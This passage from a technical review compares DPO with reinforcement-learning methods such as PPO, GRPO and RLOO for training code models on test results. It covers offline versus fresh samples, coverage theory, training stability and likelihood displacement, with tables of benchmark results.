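Xu and colleagues trained DPO less than PPO in these experiments. They ran DPO on code for one epoch (one pass through the data) because performance was already getting worse. They ran PPO for 16 epochs and kept the checkpoint that did best on a validation set. They did try several batch sizes for DPO and reported the best result.

DPO did not improve on SFT for the 13-billion-parameter model on APPS at any of the three β values tested. Its average pass@5 was 12.6% with β = 0.05, 12.0% with 0.1 and 12.3% with 0.2, while the SFT scores in the table above average 12.7%. PPO was more sensitive to β, scoring 13.0% without a KL penalty and 15.1% with β = 0.1.

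The borrowed solutions are a more likely cause of DPO's trouble. If the 34-billion-parameter SFT model did as well on the training tasks as on the test tasks, all five samples would fail on 61% of introductory tasks, 90% of interview tasks and 96% of competition tasks. For interview and competition tasks, nearly every pair would contrast a program from the dataset with one from the model. If the model did better on tasks it had seen during SFT, the true shares would be lower but probably still large. DPO may therefore have learned to tell the two sources apart, which is the risk described earlier.

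Another experiment by Xu and colleagues supports this explanation. They ran both methods on the 13-billion-parameter model, with and without SFT beforehand. SFT brings the model closer to the programs in the preference data.

| Starting and reference model | DPO, average pass@5 (%) | PPO, average pass@5 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Pretrained CodeLlama | 0.24 | 13.8 |
| CodeLlama after SFT | 12.8 | 15.1 |

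Without SFT, DPO almost completely failed, while PPO lost only 1.3 points. PPO trains on programs the policy has just written, so its training data can't be mismatched in the same way. Xu and colleagues attribute DPO's weakness to its loss, which can favour responses missing from the data, as in their example with three possible answers. Their code experiments can't separate the effect of the loss from that of mismatched pairs.

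The gap between DPO and PPO was much narrower on human-labelled dialogue, where good pairs were plentiful. Xu and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model on HH-RLHF, a set of human comparisons of chatbot replies, and scored its replies with a separate reward model. SFT scored 0.532, offline DPO 0.611, iterative DPO 0.678 and PPO 0.718. GPT-4 preferred PPO's replies to iterative DPO's by 36 to 28, with 36 ties. The three PPO improvements together raised the dialogue score only from 0.706 to 0.718. DPO's failure to beat SFT and PPO's heavy dependence on tuning were therefore specific to the code tasks.

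### Comparisons that use a reward model

Zhang and colleagues gave the two methods more similar information. They trained one SFT model, used it to write pairs of programs, and used the same pairs for DPO and to train PPO's reward model, so any errors in the labels affected both methods. The table shows pass@1 in per cent. The LeetCode column covers 160 problems from the site's weekly contests, with 100 tests each.

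| Method | HumanEval | MBPP | LeetCode |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 74.2 | 70.8 | 15.2 |
| DPO | 78.4 | 73.7 | 23.0 |
| IPO | 78.2 | 72.9 | 23.2 |
| KTO | 77.9 | 72.5 | 22.4 |
| Iterative DPO | 78.1 | 74.8 | 23.8 |
| PPO, one program per task | 78.1 | 73.8 | 25.2 |
| PPO, several programs per task | 80.2 | 75.0 | 29.8 |
| PPO, several programs, filtered | 82.9 | 75.9 | 33.0 |

Here DPO improved on SFT on every benchmark, by almost 8 points on LeetCode. With one program per task, PPO matched DPO on the two easy benchmarks and scored 2.2 points higher on LeetCode. That difference is only three or four problems, and a score of 25% on 160 problems has a standard error of about 3.4 points. PPO's lead on LeetCode grew to 6.8 points when it trained on several programs per task, and to 10 points with the filtered version, which keeps the highest-scoring program and one of the others chosen at random.

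Zhang and colleagues suggest that PPO did better because its reward model generalises to new programs and its value network assigns credit to each token. But PPO with one program per task has both advantages and barely beat DPO. The larger improvement came from comparing several programs for the same task, which is also the central idea of GRPO.

Two features of the experiment make the figures less certain. The researchers reported each method's best score from five epochs on each benchmark, which raises all the scores and makes the ranking depend partly on luck. On LeetCode, DPO also had pairs for only 400 problems, whereas PPO could train on 1,000. PPO has a real advantage in being able to use problems without pairs, but DPO could have used the other 600 too if the researchers had sampled and labelled programs for them.

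Ivison and colleagues controlled the data more tightly. They started from Tülu 2, a chat model with 13 billion parameters, and trained one model with DPO and another with PPO on each of five preference datasets. They trained PPO's reward model on the same preference pairs and took PPO's prompts from the same dataset. The coding score combines HumanEval+ and MBPP+, versions of HumanEval and MBPP with many more tests. With SFT alone, the model scored 45.1.

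| Preference data | DPO | PPO |
|---|---|---|
| StackExchange (votes on answers) | 42.4 | 46.4 |
| Chatbot Arena (user votes) | 45.9 | 46.4 |
| HH-RLHF (human comparisons) | 44.2 | 45.9 |
| Nectar (AI judgements) | 39.0 | 45.6 |
| UltraFeedback (AI judgements) | 45.9 | 47.7 |

PPO beat DPO on all five datasets, by 2.9 points on average. DPO scored below the SFT model three times, and PPO never did. Compared with SFT, DPO lost 1.6 points on average and PPO gained 1.3, so more than half of the gap came from DPO making the model worse at coding. None of the preference labels came from running programs, so the comparison provides little evidence about how well either method learns from tests. It does suggest that PPO is less likely to harm a model's coding ability when the preferences are mainly about something else. Coding was PPO's best category. Its average lead across all categories was only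 0.7 points, and DPO was 2.5 points better on truthfulness.

### DPO against GRPO

Du and colleagues compared DPO with the newer algorithm. In each round, their model receives a task, an earlier program and that program's measured running time and memory use, and tries to improve the program. A sandbox measures the new version, and the better of the two goes into the next round. The untrained Qwen model solved 28.0% of the 300 test tasks. After four rounds, the pass@1 scores were as follows.

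| Input to the model | SFT | DPO | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 48.3 | 51.7 | 57.0 |
| Without measurements | 46.3 | 50.3 | 52.5 |
| Without the earlier program | 45.3 | 47.3 | 54.2 |

GRPO led DPO by 5.3 points, or 16 tasks. The GRPO model kept improving and reached 61.7% after ten rounds, while the SFT model stayed at 48.7%. Du and colleagues report that DPO also levelled off early. They attribute this to its fixed preference pairs, which limit what the model can learn about improving its own programs.

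However, the two methods had different goals. The DPO pairs ranked human-written programs by efficiency, so they gave little direct information about correctness. GRPO's reward included a separate correctness term, which was +1 for turning a failing program into a passing one, +0.5 for keeping a program correct, −0.5 for leaving it wrong and −1 for breaking it. GRPO therefore had an advantage on pass@1 that was unrelated to the algorithm.

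The two methods also started from different models. Before GRPO, the model learned to reason before writing code by training on 2,071 responses from Gemini 2.5 Pro, a much stronger model. DPO started from the SFT model, which had learned from human programs. Some of GRPO's lead may therefore come from Gemini's examples. The lead also shrank to 2.2 points when the prompt contained no measurements, so part of it comes from the GRPO model making better use of those measurements. The experiment favours the full GRPO training process, including the Gemini examples, but it didn't test DPO on pairs that contrasted passing and failing programs.

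### Why DPO works in some experiments and fails in others

DPO can improve code models. Miao and colleagues tested three models on HumanEval, MBPP and the versions of both with extra tests, and DPO raised all 12 scores. CodeQwen1.5, for example, rose from 78.3% to 80.4% on MBPP. Zhang and colleagues found smaller gains in their Focused-DPO experiments, where plain DPO raised the base version of Qwen2.5-Coder from 83.5% to 84.8% on HumanEval, or two more problems solved, and from 79.4% to 80.2% on MBPP.

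These gains seem to contradict Xu and colleagues' results, most sharply for the 7-billion-parameter CodeLlama, which both studies tested. Miao and colleagues raised the instruction-tuned version's score on HumanEval from 39.0% to 42.7%, while Xu and colleagues' iterative DPO lowered CodeLlama's score on introductory APPS problems from 30.0% to 20.9%. The experiments differ in several ways.

| | Miao and colleagues | Xu and colleagues |
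|---|---|---|
| Programs sampled per task | 8 | 5 |
| If every sample fails | Skip the task | Borrow a solution from the dataset |
| Test problems | Short functions | Contest problems |
| Score | pass@1, always taking the likeliest token | pass@5 |

The treatment of failed tasks probably matters most. In Miao and colleagues' main experiments, the model had written both programs in every pair. They saw a drop when DeepSeek-Coder trained on another model's pairs, which fits Xu and colleagues' evidence that DPO performs worse when the model and the data don't match.

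Difficulty is closely connected, because the harder the tasks, the more often the developer has to choose between skipping and borrowing.

The choice of score could also explain part of the conflict. Suppose a model passes each of two tasks 20% of the time, giving it a pass@1 of 20% and a pass@5 of 67%. If training raises the pass rate to 50% on one task and lowers it to zero on the other, pass@1 rises to 25% but pass@5 falls to 48%. DPO could therefore improve pass@1 while lowering pass@5. Xu and colleagues report only pass@5 for APPS, so it isn't possible to tell from their results whether this happened.

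Miao and colleagues cite coarse rewards as a reason to prefer DPO to PPO, but they didn't run PPO, so their experiments provide no evidence that DPO beats RL.

### The baseline of imitating passing programs

A simpler way to use test results is rejection-sampling fine-tuning, which means running SFT on the model's own programs that pass the tests. If DPO or RL does better, the gain must come from something more than training on correct programs.

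The results vary widely. When Miao and colleagues compared this method with the original models, nine of the 12 scores fell, two stayed the same and one rose, although they describe the method as an improvement. The pairs came from only about 3,000 tasks, and the models had already been through extensive instruction tuning, so training on a small set of their own programs may have added little.

Zhang and colleagues compared PPO with two imitation methods that used the reward model to choose programs. RAFT, which imitates the highest-scoring of several programs, reached only 17.8% on LeetCode. BOND trains the policy to match the distribution of these highest-scoring programs, and repeats this for four rounds with new programs. It scored 80.8% on HumanEval, 75.2% on MBPP and 30.0% on LeetCode. These scores are about the same as those of PPO with several programs per task, and the LeetCode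 score is 7 points higher than DPO's.

When Zhang and colleagues gave PPO only the highest-scoring program for each task, though, it scored 16.8% on LeetCode, barely above SFT. It scored 33.0% when they also gave it a random lower-scoring program. PPO seems to need the contrast between better and worse programs, as DPO does by design.

In a small test, supervised fine-tuning (SFT) outperformed GRPO. Maveli, Vergari and Cohen (2026), in *Are you Synthesizing or Recalling?*, trained gpt-oss-20B, an open OpenAI model, to write well-known algorithms in seven programming languages. They trained one copy with GRPO on 447 examples, and another with SFT on its own correct programs for the 367 examples it could already solve. On 152 problems about other algorithms, the original model passed 90.1%, the GRPO version 92.1% and the SFT version 94.1%.

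SFT and GRPO differ by three problems. Maveli and colleagues repeated the SFT experiment on three random train-test splits of the algorithms, and the average gain was 0.9 points with a standard deviation of 3.7, so the original gain of 3.9 points could easily be luck. Their version of GRPO was also unusual because a group contained programs for one algorithm in different languages and input formats, so a program's advantage depends partly on how hard its language is. GRPO gained 14.3 points in JavaScript and lost 9.5 in C++, but each language had 21 problems, so the gain was three problems and the loss was two.

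A more careful test outside programming favours GRPO. *Is it RL or Data?* (2026) compared it with rejection-sampling fine-tuning on a synthetic counting task, using a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model. Both methods used the same prompts and automatic checker, and the researchers fixed their predictions before training. GRPO led by 8.4 to 10.9 points on the three sets of prompts. Repeating rejection-sampling fine-tuning for three rounds with new samples narrowed the 10.9-point gap by 3.2 points. One artificial task isn't enough to estimate how large the difference would be for code. However, this model had much more to learn than gpt-oss-20B, which failed only 15 of its 152 problems before training.

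Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) can also compete with DPO. *Learning to Align Human Code Preferences* (2025) finds that SFT works best when a task has a verifiably best solution, and that following SFT with DPO helps more when there is no such solution. Tasks labelled by tests fall somewhere between the two, because a program that passes is correct but not necessarily the best.

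## Does the advantage come from the algorithm or from fresh samples?

A developer who switches from offline DPO to GRPO changes both the loss and the source of the programs, which are fresh samples from the policy instead of stored pairs. Either change could produce a gain, and it takes four training runs to separate their effects, one for each combination of loss and data source.

| | Stored programs | Fresh programs |
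|---|---|---|
| DPO loss | Offline DPO | Online DPO |
| Policy-gradient loss | Offline RL | Ordinary RL, such as GRPO |

REINFORCE, RLOO, PPO and GRPO use policy-gradient losses, which weight each program's log-probability by its advantage. Most comparisons on code test offline or iterative DPO against ordinary RL. They change both the loss and how recently the samples were generated, so they can't show which change mattered.

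### Three of the four runs, on mathematics

Lanchantin and colleagues carried out three of the four runs, using mathematics rather than code. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on problems from NuminaMath, a large collection with reference answers. A response counted as correct if a checking tool could match its final answer to the reference. The table gives percentage accuracy on the 500 problems in Math500 and on 1,980 held-out NuminaMath problems, with standard errors in brackets.

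| Training | Math500 | NuminaMath |
|---|---|---|
| None | 47.4 (1.6) | 33.9 (0.6) |
| Offline DPO | 53.7 (1.6) | 36.4 (0.6) |
| Semi-online DPO, generator refreshed every 100 updates | 58.9 (1.2) | 39.3 (0.4) |
| Semi-online DPO, generator refreshed every 10 updates | 57.2 (1.1) | 39.4 (0.5) |
| Online DPO | 58.7 (1.2) | 39.6 (0.5) |
| GRPO | 58.1 (1.3) | 38.8 (0.5) |

Adding fresh samples while keeping the same DPO loss raised scores by 5.0 points on Math500 and 3.2 on NuminaMath. When both methods used fresh samples, DPO scored less than a point higher than GRPO on each benchmark. On this evidence, GRPO's whole lead over offline DPO comes from the fresh samples. Samples from a generator up to 100 updates old worked as well as samples from one that was always current.

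The comparison is unusually well controlled because the same model wrote all the training responses. Lanchantin and colleagues also saw no substantial change in results when they changed the loss to pair every correct response in a group with every incorrect one, or when they then added the GRPO loss. However, the standard errors come from sampling 50 answers per problem, so they don't include variation between training runs.

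The methods ranked in the same order in chat training, with a wider gap. Here a reward model scored the responses, and GPT-4o judged the trained models on AlpacaEval, a benchmark of general instructions. The win rate was 32.0% before training, 39.4% after offline DPO, 62.8% after online DPO and 59.1% after GRPO.

### Partial evidence from code

None of the code experiments described so far tests this as cleanly. Zhang and colleagues gained only 0.8 points on LeetCode by moving from offline to iterative DPO, but iterative DPO rarely refreshes its pairs. Xu and colleagues' iterative DPO scored below SFT, but many of its pairs probably contained borrowed solutions that the policy had not written.

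In *Towards Better Correctness and Efficiency in Code Generation*, Feng, Yang and colleagues (2025) compared offline DPO with ordinary RL on a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Coder model. The model itself had written the stored programs used for DPO. The table gives pass@1 in per cent on Mercury, which has 256 LeetCode problems, and EvalPerf, which has 109 easier problems.

| Training | Mercury | EvalPerf |
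|---|---|---|
| None | 77.2 | 77.5 |
| Offline DPO, pairs of a passing and a failing program | 87.1 | 87.2 |
| Offline DPO, half the pairs contrasting a faster and a slower program | 85.5 | 81.9 |
| GRPO | 87.5 | 81.4 |
| RLOO | 89.9 | 82.5 |

When every preference pair contrasted a passing solution with a failing one, offline DPO came within 0.4 points of GRPO on Mercury, a difference of about one problem, and beat both RL algorithms on EvalPerf by around 5 points. If training on stored samples hurt performance on code as much as it did on mathematics, DPO should have done worse than this.

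The RL runs also rewarded speed, though. A program that failed a test scored 0, and passing programs scored from 1 for the slowest in a group up to 2 for the fastest. When Feng and colleagues based the speed reward on ordinary test inputs instead of specially demanding ones, GRPO's Mercury score rose from 87.5% to 90.7%. That change mattered more than the choice between GRPO and DPO. They think stored pairs limited speed more than correctness because the untrained model rarely wrote fast solutions to hard problems.

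### Policy gradients on stored programs

The remaining combination is a policy-gradient loss on stored programs, which Wu and colleagues at the Technical University of Darmstadt tested in May 2026. They applied the RLOO loss to human-written Python programs from CodeNet, a dataset that records whether each submission passed, so they did not generate or test new programs during training. The table shows results on APPS+ for the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Coder model, in per cent.

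| Training | Introductory, pass@1 | Introductory, pass@10 | Competition, pass@1 | Competition, pass@10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.50 | 11.90 | 1.42 | 8.22 |
| SFT | 9.21 | 16.50 | 1.38 | 6.29 |
| RLOO | 6.98 | 13.80 | 2.06 | 8.04 |
| RLOO with GRPO's advantages | 7.72 | 14.70 | 2.67 | 11.54 |

On competition problems, SFT lowered pass@10 while the best RL version raised it by 3.3 points. This suggests that learning from failing programs as well as passing ones helps, even when the programs are old. SFT was better on introductory problems, but something other than difficulty, perhaps the answer format, may have held down the untrained model's score on them. That model solved 7.0% of interview problems, which should be harder.

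The smaller model, with 0.5 billion parameters, improved very little with ordinary advantages. Its pass@1 on interview problems was 0.06% before training and 0.59% after training with GRPO's advantages, compared with 1.87% after SFT. It reached 2.15% only when Wu and colleagues replaced each advantage with its exponential. The exponential makes every weight positive, so training becomes a weighted form of imitation that raises the probability of all the programs, and of the better ones most.

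Wu and colleagues showed that a policy-gradient loss can learn from stored programs. They had no DPO baseline, and without an online baseline their results can't show how much better fresh programs would have been.

*Performance, Efficiency and Collapse* (Anand, Pachika and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up from the same university, found larger gains after training six models on 8,321 CodeNet submissions. On MBPP, the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model rose from 64% to 79% after one pass through the data. A 0.5-billion-parameter model rose from 0% to 48%, but Wu and colleagues had measured 36.2% for an untrained model of that family and size. In the follow-up's examples, the untrained model repeated the task and then produced stray words, so much of the smaller model's gain probably came from learning to answer with a function at all. The scores after training are also the best across several learning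 rates and ten epochs.

By the tenth epoch, the 7-billion-parameter model scored 0%. The way the two losses work suggests a reason. In ordinary RL, a failing program that has become rare seldom appears in new samples, so the updates stop lowering its probability. If that probability falls from 1% to 0.01%, the program's chance of appearing in a group of eight samples falls from about 8% to 0.08%. Offline DPO keeps training on the same failing program, but the weight in its gradient shrinks as the margin grows. The Darmstadt loss on stored programs has neither safeguard, so it keeps lowering the failing program's probability with undiminished strength, much like the unweighted version of DPO that degenerated in Rafailov and colleagues' experiment. This weakness comes from combining the loss with stored programs, since fresh samples would remove it without any change to the loss.

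Anand and colleagues argue that stored human code is nearly on-policy because the models learned from human code in pretraining. At the start of training, the next token in the stored programs scored almost as high as the model's top-scoring token. But a close match at each token doesn't mean the model would write the whole program, because small mismatches multiply over its length.

New programs can help even if the policy didn't write them. In a separate run, Anand and colleagues took the 0.5-billion-parameter model at its peak of 42% on MBPP and continued training with different stored solutions to the same problems. It reached 46%.

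Good stored data can also make the disadvantage of offline training harder to see. In *OffSeeker*, Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter web-research agent entirely offline, with SFT and then DPO. It scored 26.6% on a set of difficult Chinese-language searches, slightly above the 25.5% of a 32-billion-parameter agent whose training included online RL. However, SFT on records from stronger models had already brought it to 24.2%, and another 8-billion-parameter agent reached 31.8% with online RL.

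### If checking is easier than writing

In theory, fresh samples shouldn't help preference training. Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) prove in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* that DPO and RL with a reward model reach the same policy if the policy and the reward model can represent the same set of rewards and training finds the exact optimum. Both methods start from the same human comparisons, so scoring new samples with a reward model trained on those comparisons can't add information about what people prefer.

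In practice, online DPO's win rate was 10 to 12 points higher than offline DPO's when Swamy and colleagues trained Pythia models to summarise forum posts. Both methods used the DPO loss and took the same number of updates. For online DPO, the policy wrote 25 summaries of each post, a reward model trained on the same comparisons as the offline pairs ranked them, and the policy trained on the best and the worst. The gap was similar whether the researchers used all the comparisons or only a fraction.

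Nearly tripling the number of posts for online DPO barely helped, so more data didn't seem to be the reason. Swamy and colleagues favour the explanation that a good summary is easier to recognise than to write. If so, a reward model can learn to recognise good summaries from fairly few comparisons, and RL only has to search among policies that score well on that model. DPO has the harder task of learning to write good summaries directly from the comparisons.

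They tested this with two tasks where checking should be no easier than writing. In the first, writing two-word summaries, the online advantage shrank to about 1 point. The second rewarded overlap with a particular human-written summary, and online training brought no gain. A reward model can check such a response only if it has learned to predict the human summary, and a policy that had learned the same could write it out. Both results fit the explanation, but the second also has a simpler one. A reward model that can't learn to predict the human summaries gives poor feedback, so fresh samples are of little use.

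Code breaks an assumption of the equivalence proof, because running tests on a fresh program produces information that the stored data didn't contain. Fresh samples should therefore help on code even if Swamy and colleagues are wrong about why they help with summaries. Under their explanation, the advantage on code should also be large, because the checker already exists and doesn't have to be learned. It should be largest on contest problems, where solutions are hard to find but quick to test.

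RL's lead over DPO does grow from zero on short functions to 19 points on contest problems, though those comparisons also differed in data and tuning. The results from Lanchantin and colleagues fit the prediction less well. Offline DPO achieved 56% of online DPO's gain on Math500, with an exact checker, but only 24% on AlpacaEval, with a learned reward model. The online advantage was therefore smaller with exact checking. This is only weak evidence against the prediction, because the two scales aren't really comparable and the chat models may have gained partly by writing longer answers.

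### What the stored pairs cover

Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024), in *The Importance of Online Data*, give a different reason for the gap. They assume that the reference model wrote the stored pairs, and ask how well it covers the responses that a trained policy might produce. They measure coverage by the smallest number $C$ for which

$$\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} \le C$$

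for every task and response. A policy that always writes a program with a reference probability of 0.01 has a ratio of 100. If the reference probability is one in a billion, the ratio is a billion.

Offline DPO needs the bound to hold for every possible policy, including those that write nonsense. RL with a KL penalty needs it to hold only for policies within a certain KL divergence of the reference model. Song and colleagues prove that in both cases the shortfall from the best policy is at most proportional to $C\sqrt{\varepsilon}$, where $\varepsilon$ is the average squared error of the learned reward on the reference model's responses. $C$ is never larger for RL than for DPO, and it can be far smaller.

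To see why DPO needs the stronger condition, suppose there are three programs and the stored pairs contain only programs 1 and 2.

| Program | Reference model | Best policy | Another policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.63 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.27 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 0.10 |

The last two columns have the same DPO loss because program 1 is 2.33 times as likely as program 2 in both. Yet the policy on the right writes program 3 a tenth of the time, and its KL divergence from the reference model is infinite. RL would sample program 3 and incur the KL penalty. The example resembles Xu and colleagues' case with three answers, but it doesn't need one answer to win every comparison, and the implicit rewards of programs 1 and 2 are nearly right.

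Song and colleagues then tried a partial remedy called hybrid preference optimisation (HyPO). It keeps the DPO loss on stored pairs and adds a KL penalty estimated from fresh samples, which need no preference labels. On forum summaries with a 2.8-billion-parameter model, the win rate rose from 44.4% to 50.5%, and the KL divergence fell from 69 to 49. Fresh samples can therefore help even without labels, by showing where the policy has drifted. This can't fully explain the advantage, because HyPO still did worse than published PPO results, and Swamy and colleagues found a gap even when both runs used the same form of regularisation.

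With correct tests as the reward, RL has no reward error, so $\varepsilon$ is zero and the bound implies no shortfall. Offline DPO's labels are also exact, but they cover only a handful of programs per task, and the policy has to generalise to the rest. The theory therefore predicts a clear advantage for RL on code. But the bound assumes that training finds the best policy for the given reward, and a policy that never writes a passing program learns nothing from pass-or-fail rewards, however accurate the tests are.

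### When good programs are rare

*Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms* (Tang, Guo and colleagues, 2024) isolated the effect of sampling by using the IPO loss for both online and offline training. On four datasets of summaries and chat, online training gave better responses at the same KL divergence from the SFT model, and its best results were also better. If anything, the test favoured offline training, because the researchers tried many settings for it and only one for online training.

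Neither narrow coverage nor low-quality responses in the stored data convincingly explained the gap, and larger models didn't close it. Offline training did improve when its data resembled the starting policy's own responses. Tang and colleagues also found that the offline policies were better than the online ones at telling which of two responses was preferred, but worse at writing responses. A DPO model could likewise learn to rank a stored program that passes its tests above one that fails without getting much better at writing code.

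They find the online advantage surprising only because the scores came from a reward model trained on the same comparisons. They say online RL has a clear advantage when the true reward is available. Code with reliable tests is close to that case.

Tajwar, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data*, studied when fresh samples matter most. In one experiment, they used PPO to train language models to produce responses of a certain length. Fresher samples led to faster learning and better results when the reward favoured the shortest responses, which the starting policy rarely produced, but the age of the samples hardly mattered when the reward favoured responses of average length, which were already common.

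For code, this predicts that stored programs will be enough on tasks the policy already passes fairly often, and that fresh ones will matter more as passes get rarer. But with the length reward, a slightly shorter response always scored slightly better, so the policy could approach the goal in small steps. Test rewards often don't allow this because they are all-or-nothing, so a program that comes closer to passing scores no higher.

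Wu and colleagues' untrained model solved only 8.2% of competition problems within ten attempts, so at least nine in ten groups of eight fresh programs would contain no passing program. The stored groups always contained one because people had already solved the problems. Fresh samples may therefore help most on tasks of medium difficulty, where the policy fails often but not almost always. To test this, researchers would have to train one code model with each algorithm on both stored and fresh samples, then split the results by each task's starting pass rate.

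## Which method is more stable, and how does each fail?

"Stable" can mean that a training run doesn't break down, that its result doesn't depend on a few settings, or that the model keeps the abilities it started with. Neither DPO nor RL is clearly better in all three senses.

| | DPO | RL |
|---|---|---|
| Breakdown | Can diverge suddenly | Can collapse when almost no program passes |
| Settings | Few settings, but sensitive to the source of the pairs | Sensitive to batch size, normalisation and clipping |
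| Lost abilities | Chosen programs can become less likely | Samples lose variety |

Online DPO shares some of RL's problems, because it also trains on samples from a changing policy.

### When a run breaks down

In their experiments on mathematics and chat, Lanchantin and colleagues often saw DPO training diverge without warning. This happened less often when they raised epsilon, a setting in Adam, the optimiser that turns gradients into parameter changes. Adam divides each gradient by its recent typical size plus epsilon. For a parameter with a steady gradient of 0.000001, an epsilon of 10⁻⁸ gives 99% of a full-sized step, while an epsilon of 10⁻⁴ gives about 1%. A very small epsilon therefore turns tiny, noisy gradients into large updates. DPO may be especially prone to this because its gradient shrinks as the margin grows. A larger epsilon slows learning, but a higher learning rate can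 make up for that.

Online DPO on mathematics could also fail because responses kept getting shorter. Early in training, short answers were more often correct than long ones, so the preference pairs favoured short ones. In runs with a fixed reference model, response length and accuracy sometimes collapsed together, and faster training made this more likely. When the researchers updated the reference model along with the generator, training stayed stable and responses slowly grew longer.

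GRPO was less stable when the loss divided each response's contribution by its length. Lanchantin and colleagues ran GRPO only on samples from the current policy, so their experiments don't show how well it works with samples from earlier versions of the policy.

RL can break down just as badly on code. *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes a model that collapsed within 30 steps of RL training to edit programs. Its entropy, a measure of how varied its next-token choices are, fell from 0.42 to 0.03, and its outputs shrank to about four tokens. The paper attributes the collapse to a combination of pass-or-fail rewards, very few passes, and equal upper and lower clipping limits. This can't be the whole explanation, because groups in which every program fails produce no update. The collapse must have started elsewhere, perhaps in the few groups with a pass.

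RL can also run into trouble because it often uses one program to generate samples quickly and another to train the model. Lanchantin and colleagues, for example, used vLLM for generation and fairseq2 for training. Small differences in arithmetic can make the same parameters produce slightly different probabilities in the two programs. If the training software gives every token a probability 0.1% lower than the sampling software did, the two probabilities for a 2,000-token response differ by a factor of 7.4. The samples are then slightly off-policy even when the parameters are current, and PPO's ratio is wrong if its two probabilities come from different programs. DPO's loss doesn't use the sampling probability, so the mismatch affects it less.

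### How much depends on a few settings

In experiments by Xu and colleagues, PPO's results on code depended heavily on advantage normalisation and batch size. Later training recipes include several safeguards from the start. To keep training stable, *ReCode* (2025) dropped the KL penalty, weighted all tokens equally and raised the upper clipping limit to 1.28 when training a code model for 1,600 steps.

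The choice among RL algorithms seems to matter less than these details. In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained models on mathematics with six algorithms, including PPO, GRPO and RLOO. The trained models' pass@1 fell short of the untrained model's pass@256 by similar amounts, from 42.6 points for RLOO to 43.9 for GRPO. Group size had a modest effect in Lanchantin and colleagues' experiments, where GRPO scored 55.7% on Math500 with groups of 4, 58.1% with 8 and 57.6% with 12.

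DPO has fewer settings, but good values don't always carry over from one task to another. For online DPO, Lanchantin and colleagues used these:

| Setting | Mathematics | Chat |
|---|---|---|
| β | 0.1 | 0.01 |
| Adam's epsilon | 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁸ |
| Limit on gradient size | 1.0 | 0.1 |
| Reference model | Refreshed | Fixed |

Refreshing the generator every 100 updates worked well on mathematics but was too unstable with the chat settings. For offline DPO on code, the source of the pairs probably matters more than any number in this table, since Xu and colleagues' results barely changed with β but collapsed without prior SFT.

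### How DPO makes chosen programs less likely

In the worked pair, the DPO loss fell even though the passing program became less likely. In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) use the term "likelihood displacement" for a drop in the average log-probability of the chosen responses. The drop is harmless if the lost probability goes to equally good responses, which for code would mean other correct programs.

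DPO can make the preferred response less likely, and this isn't always harmless. When Razin and colleagues trained OLMo-1B on a single prompt to prefer the answer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to as little as 0.01, and "Yes" was among the answers that became more likely. In a more realistic test, they used DPO to train Llama-3-8B-Instruct to refuse unsafe requests, but its refusal rate fell from 74.4% to 33.4%. In over 70% of the training pairs, both responses were refusals, so training had made the less preferred refusal less likely.

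The cause lies in how a language model represents tokens. The model summarises the text so far as a list of numbers, called a hidden state, and scores each possible next token by how well the token's vector matches that state. DPO moves the hidden state in the direction of the chosen token's vector minus the rejected token's. If the two vectors are similar, most of their shared part cancels, and the remaining direction may match a third token's vector better than the chosen token's.

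In an invented example, the chosen answer "No" has the vector (1, 0) and the rejected answer "Never" has the vector (1, 1), so the hidden state moves by (1, 0) − (1, 1) = (0, −1).

| Answer | Vector | Change in score | Probability before | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No (chosen) | (1, 0) | 0 | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| Never (rejected) | (1, 1) | −1 | 0.05 | 0.02 |
| Yes | (−1, −0.5) | +0.5 | 0.35 | 0.48 |

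"No" was 12 times as likely as "Never" and is now about 33 times as likely, so the DPO loss has improved. But both have become less likely, and nearly all of the probability they lost has gone to "Yes".

### Why near-identical programs are risky

The chosen and rejected programs in a pair often differ in one small detail. Suppose the chosen program has `<=` where the rejected one has `<`, and all other tokens are the same. The gradients from the tokens before the difference cancel exactly. For the tokens after it, the DPO loss raises their probability in the chosen program and lowers it in the rejected one. These gradients nearly cancel too, because the model's hidden states are nearly the same in both programs. The remaining gradient comes mostly from the one token that differs, much like in the experiment with one-word answers.

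To find risky pairs, Razin and colleagues derived the centred hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score. Let $H^+$ be the sum of the hidden states over the chosen response and $H^-$ the sum over the rejected one. Then

$$\text{CHES} = \langle H^+, H^- \rangle - \lVert H^+ \rVert^2$$

where the angle brackets denote the inner product, which is large when two vectors point the same way. A higher score predicts more displacement. Two identical responses score zero, and two responses with unrelated hidden states score far below zero. Length matters as well. If every hidden state were the same vector of length 1, a 40-token chosen response and a 60-token rejected one would score 40 × 60 − 40² = 800. With the lengths swapped, the score would be −1,200.

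On two chat datasets, pairs with higher CHES scores caused larger falls in the probability of chosen responses, while pairs with the lowest scores caused it to rise. Edit distance, which counts the changes needed to turn one text into the other, did not predict displacement, so similar text alone is not a reliable warning sign. Razin and colleagues didn't test code. Focused-DPO improved code models with pairs built to share long stretches, though it also put extra weight on the part that differed.

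### Squeezing probability onto likely outputs

Ren and Sutherland (2024), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, describe a "squeezing effect" that explains where much of the lost probability goes. When training pushes one token down, the scores of all other tokens rise in proportion to their current probabilities. Likely tokens therefore gain most, and if the rejected token was already rare, these likely tokens can take probability from everything else.

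The table shows one large step that pushes down a single token, with no chosen token to push up.

| Token | Before | After pushing down D | After pushing down A |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 89.0% | 74.3% |
| B | 15% | 8.7% | 19.8% |
| C | 4% | 2.1% | 4.7% |
| D | 1% | 0.2% | 1.1% |

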